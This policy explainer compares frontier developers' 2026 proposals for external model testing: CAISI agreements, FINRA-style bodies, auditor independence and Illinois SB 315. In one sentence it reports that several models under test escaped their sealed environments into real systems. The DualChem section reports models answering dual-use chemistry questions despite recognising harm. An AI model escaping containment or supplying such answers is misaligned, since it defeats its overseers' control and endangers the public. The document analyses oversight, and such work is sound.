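# Conditions frontier developers attach to accepting external model testing

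## What developers have agreed to, and how to tell whether a testing duty binds

External testing of an artificial intelligence model is examination of the model by people outside the company that built it, who may work for a government, a private firm or a non-profit. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. In the summer of 2026, three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each set out in writing what kind of outside testing they would accept. All three attached conditions that a testing mandate (a legal duty to submit a model or a company to external testing) must meet before the company will support it. Some conditions protect trade secrets or prevent a slow agency from delaying a product indefinitely. Some, in the wrong combination, produce a toothless mandate, which a developer can fully obey without changing any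 release date or safeguard it would have chosen anyway. The text of a toothless mandate can look much like the text of an effective one.

### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. DualChem tests both. The data company Scale AI built it with the US government's testing centre and released it in October 2026. It consists of 600 realistic chemistry questions where the same answer could be used for good or harm, and Scale put them to roughly 30 frontier models. On capability, the models were generally right about half the time and the best about two thirds of the time, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. On safeguards, the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a possible harmful use.

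An audit checks whether a company followed stated rules, often rules it wrote itself. The US road safety agency does an evaluation when it puts dummies in cars and runs the cars into walls, an example the Associated Press used in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Someone auditing the manufacturer would go through its files to see whether it had followed its own crash-testing manual, and wouldn't need to see a car.

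So a company can pass an audit with a dangerous model if its rules are lax and it has followed them. It can also do well in an evaluation and then neglect the monitoring that made the result good. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that large developers hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with safety requirements, and that a government body separately evaluate the most capable models before release. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes an "independent evaluator" who gets access to the models but publishes a review of the developer's own risk report, so the job is part evaluation and part audit. When a bill calls for an "audit" or an "evaluation," it is worth checking whether it requires anyone to test the model itself.

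### CAISI and its agreements

The government body in OpenAI's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already exists. It is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it and made it what the Commerce Department calls industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI systems. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It works by voluntary agreement, so a company can decline to have its models tested.

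The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the two older agreements continue on renegotiated terms. On 24 June Kuo (2026), in *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates*, described Meta as the only major US developer still without an agreement. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that the company hoped to sign soon, but not that it had signed.

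These agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers also often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This access matters more than the number of evaluations, because a model that refuses a question about nerve agents may still contain the answer. Testers who see only the refusal learn little about what someone could get from the model by stealing it or finding a way around its safeguards.

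CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump ordered federal agencies in late September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The agreements and the developers' proposals predate the change, so they use the name CAISI.

The centre is poorly equipped for the role that some developers want to give it. The Associated Press report in La Nación, from November 2026, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It lost two directors in 2026, the first within days of hiring him, and has had no permanent head since. The same report said that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but on 16 October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, jointly with two federal security agencies, according to The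 Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Members of Congress had been asking since August about a narrower gap, the missing public reports on how safely particular AI systems perform.

### From agreements to requests for law

The idea of a legal duty predates the 2026 proposals. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) predicted that some form of outside testing would eventually be required for deploying AI models widely. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which standards to test against, so it proposed running trial versions to collect evidence before introducing a full regime. For two years, the voluntary agreements in effect served as those trials.

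Then four texts appeared within six weeks, and they are the ones to compare on every condition.

OpenAI's blueprint is dated 2 June 2026 and went online the next day. It proposes federal legislation that would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models once CAISI has the expertise and capacity to conduct it.

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. Its recommendations to governments, written mainly for the US federal government, would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. Anthropic says it is more confident about some parts than others.

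Google's white paper followed on 25 June. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced it on the company's behalf in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). He described an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight that would set safety standards and verify "independent, voluntary audits".

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the essay of 14 July, is harder to classify. Demis Hassabis signed it as head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but it reads as a personal statement. It proposes a standards body whose reviews would be voluntary at first. Once the body's tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. Walker's summary has no such second stage, so a reference to "Google's position" on compulsory testing is unclear unless it names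 the text.

None of the four is a bill, and their criteria for which companies to cover differ. Anthropic would cover companies that use more than 10^25 computing operations in training and have either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Hassabis would use scores on a set of regularly updated benchmarks.

Press accounts made the agreement sound closer than this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, from 16 July, presented the heads of the three laboratories as converging on "remarkably similar prescriptions". They agreed that outsiders should examine frontier models before public release, but they did not agree on the terms. Axios summed up Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as wanting a federal agency that could block releases from the first day, but his company's Framework presents blocking powers as a range of options and allows for governments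 to begin with something lighter. For OpenAI's Sam Altman, Axios relied on a newspaper article about an international forum, a different proposal from the blueprint.

Over the summer, several models under test escaped their sealed environments and got into real systems. In an August letter about Meta's part in these incidents, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards before something worse happened. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which declared the company's support for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation and endorsed two California bills on independent assessors and AI auditors. It referred to the June blueprint for the details, so the blueprint is still the source for OpenAI's terms.

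The federal response so far has been another voluntary document. At the White House on 29 September, technology executives signed an accord under which their firms would commission independent external assessments and set up board committees to receive the audit reports. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) lists the signatories. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that a new White House task force also has 120 days to recommend a federal approach, so its recommendations are due in early 2027 unless the White House extends its work.

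| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI | Own published text on testing terms | Accord of 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Since August 2024, renegotiated | Blueprint, 2 June 2026 | Signed |
| Anthropic | Since August 2024, renegotiated | Framework, 10 June 2026 | Signed |
| Google | Since May 2026 | White paper, 25 June; Hassabis essay, 14 July | Signed |
| xAI | Since May 2026 | Nothing comparable | Elon Musk signed |
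| Microsoft | Since May 2026 | Nothing comparable | Chief executive at the meeting, not a listed signatory |
| Meta | None as of 24 June 2026 | Nothing comparable | Signed |
| Amazon | Not in the 2024 or May 2026 announcements | Nothing comparable | Founder at the meeting, not a listed signatory |

Readers can easily infer too much from the lower half of the table. Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella both praised Hassabis's essay, but that does not commit them to a deadline or a redaction rule. Axios had heard that Mark Zuckerberg was writing a memo for Meta. A company's silence does not show consent or opposition, so a legislator who needs to know where these companies stand will have to ask them.

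### Three questions for any condition

A bill may contain a dozen terms about testing, and each has some reason behind it. What a reader needs is a way to see what the terms do together. Three questions are enough for most purposes:

- Can the tester find a dangerous fact?
- Does anyone besides the developer learn it in time to act?
- Does anything follow that the developer did not choose?

To find a dangerous fact about a model, testers need time, skill and access to the model, including access without its safeguards. They also need tests the model has not already seen. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely circulated tests, meaning they score well without having the ability, or the restraint, that the test is supposed to measure.

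Learning it in time usually means before release, because a developer cannot recall a model's answers once people have them. It also matters who learns it. On its face, the White House accord does badly here, because the audit reports go to committees of the company's own board, which may be conscientious but are still part of the developer.

What follows from a test is the hardest question to answer from a statute alone. An order to delay a release clearly counts as a consequence. Publicity can count too, since a company that fixes a flaw to avoid having to publish it has changed its behaviour because of the law. The strength of that pressure depends on how much of the report is redacted, or removed before anyone else reads it.

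Under CAISI's agreements, testers who get models with the safeguards off can find dangers, and officials can learn of them before release. But any changes that follow are what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", and a developer is free to make none. Axios reports that the US government stepped in twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a government that learns of a danger may find other ways to act on it. Those interventions were improvised, though, and someone drafting a testing duty can't count on the next administration to do the same.

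A duty that passes all three questions is binding but may still be unwise. Anthropic warned in 2024 that a test which measures safety well but is hard to administer would favour the companies with the most resources, while an easy test that measures it badly might achieve nothing. The three questions can identify only the second problem.

Suppose a statute requires developers to have a qualified independent organisation evaluate each covered model for catastrophic risk before release, and to publish a summary of the findings within 90 days after release. Larkfield, a developer, has a model that can guide a beginner through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. It hires a reputable firm and gives it five days with the version customers will see, with filters on. The filters block the firm's questions. The firm reports no evidence of serious risk, but adds that one odd reply on the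 last afternoon deserved another week's work. Only Larkfield receives the report, under a confidentiality clause. Larkfield releases the model on the date it had picked months before. On day 89 it publishes a two-page summary, omitting the passage about the odd reply on security grounds. Larkfield faces no penalty under the statute, which penalises only failure to hire an evaluator or to publish a summary.

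If the firm instead tests the model without filters, it finds the virus instructions and describes them in a report that only Larkfield reads. If a federal agency also receives that report two weeks before release, officials know about the danger, but the statute only empowers them to telephone Larkfield and ask what it plans to do. If the agency can delay a release but the filters stay on and the report stays confidential, officials never have a finding on which to use that power.

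## Whether the tester is a government, a private firm or an industry-funded body

If CAISI had tested Larkfield's model, the people who found the virus instructions would have been government officials. A bill that relies on private testers needs a separate duty to report such findings to the government, while a bill that names a government tester does not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disagree about who should test models, and Hassabis's plan differs from Google's.

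### What each proposal would set up

OpenAI would give the federal government the main role in testing. Private organisations certified by CAISI would supplement CAISI's evaluations with periodic reviews, because testing only at release leaves gaps. OpenAI wants these reviews to cover how a company uses powerful models internally, how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and how far AI is speeding up AI development itself. CAISI would write the standards and receive the findings.

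States would have no comparable role. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) argued in July against giving states "highly technical reviews that are better handled by federal experts". Two months later, OpenAI endorsed the California bills on assessors and auditors, so it seems to object more to state officials examining models than to a state requiring that someone examine them.

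Anthropic starts with private evaluators but doesn't seem to prefer them, since it writes that a government agency could "ideally" do the whole job, including the overall judgement of risk. On its policy page, Anthropic also supports testing by governments with the technical capacity for it, and says it also submits models to the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart.

Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which Walker announced, calls the industry-backed body a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO). The industry would fund it, and companies would become members once they had built a frontier model.

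FARO would mostly set standards and oversee checks done by others. In the first phase, professional audit firms would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, the published rules on which risks it tests for and how it responds to the results. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to FARO that it had followed those rules, but FARO would not need access to the model. Once FARO had adopted technical standards, developers might have to submit their models for examination by independent auditors rather than FARO. Google would also keep the separate programmes that give national security agencies early access to some models.

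The standards body in Hassabis's essay would do its own testing, together with federal agencies and the National Laboratories, the government's large research centres. Outside auditors could help. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, since the body would need world-class staff and a lot of computing power. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls this plan "Google's proposal", which blurs the difference between Hassabis's body, which would examine models, and Google's, which would for some time only supervise reviews of paperwork.

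| Proposal | Who does the checking first | Who might do it later | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI, once it has the capacity | CAISI, plus certified private assessors between releases | Taxpayers for CAISI; federal grants could support the assessors |
| Anthropic | At least one private evaluator, within six months | Possibly a government evaluator | Left open; government money and a common industry fund are among the options |
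| Google | Audit firms, looking at procedures | Independent auditors, looking at models | Industry |
| Hassabis | The standards body, with federal agencies and National Laboratories | The same, with more tests of its own | Mostly industry |

### Whether any developer wants government alone

None of these four proposals would limit testing to government. Lehane comes closest in the July article, writing that "the federal government should lead the testing and evaluation of the most advanced systems", but others could still take part under government leadership. In the blueprint behind the article, OpenAI calls for "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper" and would leave developers free to show a model to outside researchers before or during CAISI's review.

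Anthropic writes that a government evaluator "could eventually supplement or even substitute for an independent evaluator ecosystem". The company thus accepts government-only testing as a possible end point, though it doesn't ask for it.

Microsoft and xAI have praised Hassabis's essay without setting out terms. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Nadella endorsed the idea, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Kahn quotes Musk calling it "certainly a good starting point for discussions". Altman called it "thoughtful", though it differs from OpenAI's blueprint. Kahn's list of supporters includes nobody from Meta or Amazon.

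### How FINRA works

Hassabis names the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model, and Google lists it as one of several examples. FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers and brokerage firms. The industry pays for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises it. Google says such organisations write and enforce rules that bind their members, while a government agency keeps the ultimate veto. Its other examples include the body that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid and the one that oversees audits of public companies.

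To guard against control by the firms that fund it, FINRA must have more public governors than industry representatives, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Neither AI proposal specifies which group would hold a majority. Google's board would include independent directors and industry representatives, while Hassabis's would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. A bill could therefore copy FINRA's funding and be called FINRA-style, yet still give developers more control over the tester than brokers have over FINRA.

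Google suggests that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department supervise the body. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was considering a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop and that the SEC would supervise. Kahn adds that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies. That claim looks too strong, since the electricity body on Google's list answers to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Still, a drafter who wants Commerce to supervise FARO should write that power into the bill rather than assume Commerce already has it.

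### What a federal tester has that others lack

OpenAI bases its argument for CAISI on advantages it says no private company can replicate: classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, secure computing, and an ability to coordinate with foreign governments.

Classified knowledge matters because a dangerous answer is hard to recognise without it. If a model explains how to grow a virus, how much that helps an attacker depends on whether the explanation solves the step at which real attempts have failed. Some of what governments know about those attempts is secret, and a tester without access to it may grade the answer as textbook material. Secure computers also matter, because testers cannot send a classified question to a model running on an ordinary commercial server.

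But much of this knowledge is in parts of government outside CAISI, as Fatima Faisal Khan points out in a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint written for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank. CAISI's staff would need clearances, and agencies outside the Commerce Department would need a channel for passing secrets into a Commerce Department test. Khan writes that these arrangements do not yet exist in usable form and may be harder to create than the intelligence was to gather. OpenAI's requests to Congress include access to classified computers for CAISI and an order for other agencies to supply people and data.

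A private body could get some of the same advantage. Google says FARO's employees could hold security clearances. Nguyen and colleagues point to RAND, a non-profit research organisation that has done classified work for decades. They propose that a small cleared group inside the intelligence agencies tell test designers what to look for, without writing the tests itself. Secrecy is therefore a stronger reason for government to be closely involved than for government employees to run every test.

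Nguyen and colleagues warn that an industry-funded body with early access to every laboratory's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. The warning applies equally to any other tester with that access, including CAISI.

A private evaluator that embarrasses its client may lose the client, whereas CAISI does not depend on fees from the companies it tests. A government tester therefore doesn't need the protections for private evaluators described in the next section, although its staff may still hope for a job at one of the companies.

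### Five developers

In her commentary, Khan questions the blueprint's assumption that the country needs a new industry of certified private assessors. She argues that governments bring in private assessors when there is too much work for officials. Her example is FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, in which accredited private firms do the assessments because there are so many services. Frontier AI has roughly five developers, so officials could assess them directly. The assessments would still be independent, because the government does not work for the developers either.

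She also expects this to be faster, since most of the private assessors do not exist yet, and harder for the industry to capture. It would keep the testing close to the classified information that OpenAI cites as its reason for wanting a federal tester. The Institute for Security and Technology commentary does allow for a mixed system if the amount of testing grows, as it would with more model versions and internal uses.

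Developers need testing for each significant model, and often again for a new version, so counting companies understates the work. Kahn noted in the same newsletter that Google announced three Gemini models at once in July 2026. Two were cheaper general models that a narrow law might exempt. The third was built for cybersecurity and initially went only to governments and trusted partners. A national security tester would presumably want to see this kind of model.

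The five-developer argument is therefore convincing for the first few years and for the most capable releases. It is less convincing for the periodic reviews, which would mean going through a company's internal systems and could occupy a team for weeks at each developer. OpenAI also assigns the release tests to officials, so the remaining disagreement with it is over whether private firms should do the rest from the beginning or only after the government has run out of staff.

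### CAISI's capacity

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first agreements with companies. The total does not show how thorough each evaluation was, so it is poor evidence that CAISI could meet a legal duty with a deadline.

Suppose a specialist costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is a guess and perhaps a low one for people AI companies want to hire. CAISI's whole $10 million budget would employ 25 of them and leave nothing for computers, security or travel.

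Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, implies about $100 million a year by Khan's reading, ten times the present figure. Congress would still have to appropriate any money it authorised.

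Most of the money would go on staff. Hassabis expects testing to need a lot of computing power, but Khan thinks computing is the smaller problem, because running a finished model costs far less than training one. CAISI lacks the experts it needs, who could earn much more at the companies they would be testing. OpenAI suggests giving CAISI the special hiring powers that Congress gave the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor factories, and bringing in people from industry temporarily. Khan replies that those powers make hiring faster but don't close the gap in pay. FARO could pay market salaries, which is probably the best practical argument for it.

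Hardly anyone outside the frontier laboratories knows how to test a frontier model well, so a competent CAISI will employ people who used to work at those laboratories and may go back. The Institute's commentary recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before staff return to industry. Politics can also block such hires. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice to run CAISI in 2026 because he had once worked for Anthropic. If former employment at a laboratory disqualifies a candidate, CAISI loses many of the people who could do the job.

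### Political pressure

A federal tester answers to the administration in power. In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to co-manage the centre. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

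By November two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried the story and quoted critics who feared that findings might be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Other people thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but the reports describe a change in who gives the orders and don't identify any test result that was changed.

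OpenAI's proposals would do little to insulate CAISI from politics. OpenAI wants the centre's director to report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet member, which would help the centre get staff and data from other agencies. A drafter worried that CAISI might soften its findings could give the director a fixed term, or require the centre to send its results to Congress as well as to the White House. The president would have less influence over an industry-funded body, but probably still some, because the supervising agency would hold the veto and the president picks the heads of most agencies.

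### Criticisms of the FINRA model

Critics of FINRA mainly complain that it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has made this criticism repeatedly. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said that its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which studied FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, though SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms involved in securities disputes, so it has an interest in the matter, but it is easy to check whether FINRA labeled any firms that year.

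Defenders of industry funding can fairly answer that tax-funded regulators also set fines too low. But an AI version of FINRA would be more vulnerable than FINRA itself because it would have fewer payers. If five developers contributed equally and one stopped, the body would lose a fifth of its income. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, proposes that the law require the payments and that someone independent manage the money. He also wants a public-interest majority on the board and limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies. Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements that cover both funding and model access, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either.

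Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis in which credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. The comparison fits a FARO less well, because a developer could not choose a different FARO the way a bond issuer could choose its agency. It fits better when a developer picks and pays a private evaluator, which could happen under Anthropic's plan if a legislature adopted the duty without the safeguards. It also applies to the audit firms in Google's plan, since developers would contract with them directly. Google proposes an industry-funded body to oversee the auditors, but this would not remove the auditors' conflict of interest.

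Nguyen and colleagues propose a more thorough structural change, in which no money from AI companies would pay for defining "safe" or "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, would run the evaluations. This addresses the conflict of interest better than any arrangement of board seats, but it requires building or coordinating several institutions, and someone other than the companies has to fund the most important one, which defines the terms.

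Gondwe also objects to the wording of Google's paper. FARO's board is supposed to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", which he expects will make caution look like a threat to the country. This is a fair criticism of a regulator's mandate, but CAISI has "innovation" in its name and would face the same argument from any administration that wanted to win the race.

There are also good reasons to want one body with access to every company. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Google similarly argues that FARO could overcome the industry's coordination problems. CAISI could do this too if it had the staff.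 Kahn lists FINRA's faults but concludes that such a body may be the closest thing to a regulator that the current administration would accept.

### Who could start first

OpenAI's blueprint sets no date by which CAISI must be ready for mandatory testing. If Congress underfunded CAISI, the testing requirement would be postponed for as long as the shortage lasted, and every developer could comply in the meantime without being tested.

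Anthropic sets a date, but it concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Six months after enactment, several developers might be looking for evaluators at the same time and finding few good ones, so the first reviews under the law might be superficial.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the opposite order, with the government doing the work first and gradually handing it over to private organisations it had approved, if a healthy market for them developed. The government would always keep the power to step in when they failed. This avoids depending on inexperienced private firms but leaves CAISI with all the work when it is weakest.

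Google's audits could probably start soonest, because large audit firms already know how to check whether a company has followed its procedures. But checking procedures would reveal little about the models themselves. Hassabis sets no date for moving from voluntary to compulsory reviews. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now directs a safety research organisation, said he understood the pragmatism but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" from one stage to the other.

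A bill could provide for more than one tester. It could set a starting date for testing, let a developer use any evaluator that meets a published standard, and send the model to CAISI or a National Laboratory if no evaluator qualifies in time. Larkfield would then face an outside test on the statutory date even if the private market developed slowly, provided that Congress had funded the public tester.

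## Who hires a private auditor and what the audit covers

Larkfield chose and paid the private firm that first reviewed its model, and decided which version the firm would see. The proposals and laws that rely on private reviewers all require them to be "independent", but most let the developer choose the firm. Requiring independence also doesn't specify what the firm has to review.

### Checking compliance and judging risk

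If Larkfield commits in its safety framework to run biological weapons tests with the filters on and have a vice-president sign the results, a compliance auditor only has to check that the records and signature exist. A risk assessor would also ask how hard the filters are to bypass. One firm could do both jobs, but if the law requires only the audit, the developer has no legal reason to pay for the assessment.

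OpenAI accepts both kinds of review, in separate provisions. The annual audit in its blueprint covers "compliance with frontier safety requirements", including whether the developer has put its framework into practice and how its internal controls work. Those requirements would oblige a company to evaluate its models for severe risks, so the auditor would have to check that the evaluations took place, but wouldn't have to repeat them or agree with the company's conclusions.

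The periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations come closer to examining risk afresh, because they cover how well the safeguards work. But to track how far AI is speeding up AI development, the assessors would use CAISI's methods to evaluate measurements that developers made themselves and shared with CAISI. OpenAI doesn't ask the assessors for an overall judgement of how dangerous a model is. The assessments can't start until CAISI has written standards and certified someone to apply them.

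Anthropic asks more of a single reviewer. Its evaluator would examine the models, gather information about the safeguards and independently assess four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. It would then publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, which the developer must issue at least every six months. In the review, the evaluator must say whether the report is informative and well reasoned, and whether it disagrees with the report's key claims, especially the overall level of risk.

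The requirement is weak on timing. Anthropic would require developers to "regularly engage" an evaluator, but the Framework does not define "regularly" or clearly require a review before each release. Suppose Larkfield publishes a risk report in January and the evaluator reviews it in March. In April Larkfield releases a much more capable model, with a system card (a document describing the model and its test results) that Larkfield wrote itself. The next risk report is due in July, so the evaluator's first published opinion of the new model might come in September, after five months of public use. The Framework's wording on penalties is also consistent with review after release, since one finding that could lead to penalties is that a developer's models "as deployed" pose a significant risk. A legislator who wants a review before each release would have to add that requirement.

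### Choosing the firm

Developers have legitimate reasons to want to choose their reviewer. The reviewer may handle a version of the model without safeguards, so the developer will want people who know the subject and whose security it trusts. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer would "retain" the annual auditor itself, but the blueprint doesn't specify who would choose among the certified organisations for the technical assessments. Under Anthropic's approach too, the developer engages the evaluator by default.

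The danger is what Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the evaluator that will ask the least of them and judge them most generously. This can happen without any dishonesty. Larkfield invites three firms to propose a plan. One wants three weeks with the unfiltered model, another wants two, and the last thinks it can do something useful in five days with the filters on. Larkfield hires the last firm for a flat fee. None of the firms owns shares in Larkfield, and the winner reports exactly what it found, but Larkfield has in effect chosen the result by selecting the least demanding test.

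### What happens when the audited company pays

Even if a law bans fees that depend on the audit's result, an auditor may still want to please the developer to win next year's contract, especially since there are few developers to sell to.

Direct evidence on how much it matters who hires the auditor comes from pollution control, not AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

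Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangements were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the source of the money. The method is also harder to copy in AI evaluation. A second team can measure the same chimney a few weeks later and compare the two readings. A second team could likewise rerun a set of virology questions on a model, but two competent evaluators might disagree on whether the overall risk is acceptable. Repeat checks would therefore work best on the parts of an evaluation that produce scores.

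### Anthropic's remedies for evaluator shopping

Anthropic lists four measures that would reduce a developer's influence over its evaluator. Government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigor of their public reasoning. The agencies could assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators. Cooling-off periods could require an evaluator's staff to wait before taking a job with a developer.

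Ratings are probably the easiest to introduce, but a well-written report on a shallow test might score well, so the criteria would need to cover the amount of testing as well as the reasoning. Random assignment deals with shopping for auditors more directly, but it needs a reasonable number of qualified firms. If only two qualify, Larkfield can probably guess which one it will get. Pooled funding removes evaluators' fear of losing a fee but not their hope of a job with the developer. A cooling-off period addresses that hope, but it may discourage specialists from becoming evaluators at all.

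The Gujarat experiment included random assignment, pooled funding and repeat checks. Anthropic's list has nothing quite like the repeat checks. The closest thing in the Framework is an option for a government agency to decide afterwards that an evaluator had too little time or access, or wasn't sufficiently qualified or disinterested.

The strength of the wording also varies. Anthropic would "require" evaluators to certify that they are independent, but says only that governments "could" adopt the other measures. A legislature could adopt the duty to engage an evaluator, leave out ratings, random assignment and the common fund, and still fairly claim to have followed the Framework.

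### Who counts as qualified

A requirement to hire a "qualified" firm has little effect until someone decides which firms qualify. OpenAI asks only for common standards for the annual auditors, so that one audit can satisfy several jurisdictions, and doesn't extend CAISI certification to them. Anthropic wants governments to publish standards for evaluators and explore a licensing system. Without licences, the agency could still check an evaluator's qualifications after the review.

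Licensing auditors in advance gives developers certainty, but it delays the first reviews until the licensing body is working. Checking auditors afterwards avoids that delay, but a developer may not discover that it hired the wrong firm until the model is on the market. A drafter could combine the two approaches by using a provisional list for the first year or two and issuing licences later.

### The Illinois audit

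Illinois was the first of the states with frontier AI laws to require audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, on which Illinois largely modelled it but which don't require such audits.

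The audit duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, such a developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". OpenAI's blueprint, which names SB 315 as one of its foundations, uses nearly the same words.

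The auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a framework, publish a report on each new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the internal controls in detail. None of these duties requires the auditor to test a model.

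The Act addresses outside testing by requiring the developer's framework to describe its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". Larkfield could write that it consults outside experts when its safety team considers this useful. If the team never considers it useful, an auditor could still find Larkfield in compliance. Larkfield would have to disclose, when it releases a model, how far outside evaluators were involved, so a reader could learn that none were.

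Larkfield can also change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A company that expects to fail next year's audit on some point could therefore weaken that commitment first, though it would have to justify the change publicly.

The developer must publish a summary of the audit's findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the report. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty, so an auditor's record of a breach may give the state attorney general grounds for a case. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and it also applies to a developer that fails to have an audit done. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

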